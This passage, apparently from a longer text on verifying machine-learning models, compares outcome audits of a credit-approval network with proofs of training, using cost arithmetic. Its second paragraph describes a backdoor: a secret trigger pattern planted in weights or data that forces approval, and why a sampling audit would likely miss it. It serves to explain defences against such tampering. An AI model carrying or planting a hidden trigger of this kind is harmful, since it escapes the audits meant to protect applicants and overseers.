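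The case for testing results is stronger for accuracy and fairness. A rejected applicant gains little from hearing that the approved algorithm ran correctly on genuine records, because a correct run can reproduce the discrimination in those records. An audit on fresh applications measures the difference in approval rates directly, and it requires much less computation. Ten thousand training steps with batches of 16 process 160,000 examples, and training on an example takes roughly three times the arithmetic of a prediction, so an audit with 10,000 predictions requires about a forty-eighth of the computation.

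Such an audit will usually miss rare behaviour. Suppose the network approves any application that contains a pattern known only to the lender's friends, and one genuine application in a million contains it by chance. A sample of 10,000 then has about a 1% chance of including such an application. A proof of training would rule out that somebody planted the pattern in the weights after training, and the credit bureau's signature on the whole dataset would stop the lender from planting it in the data.
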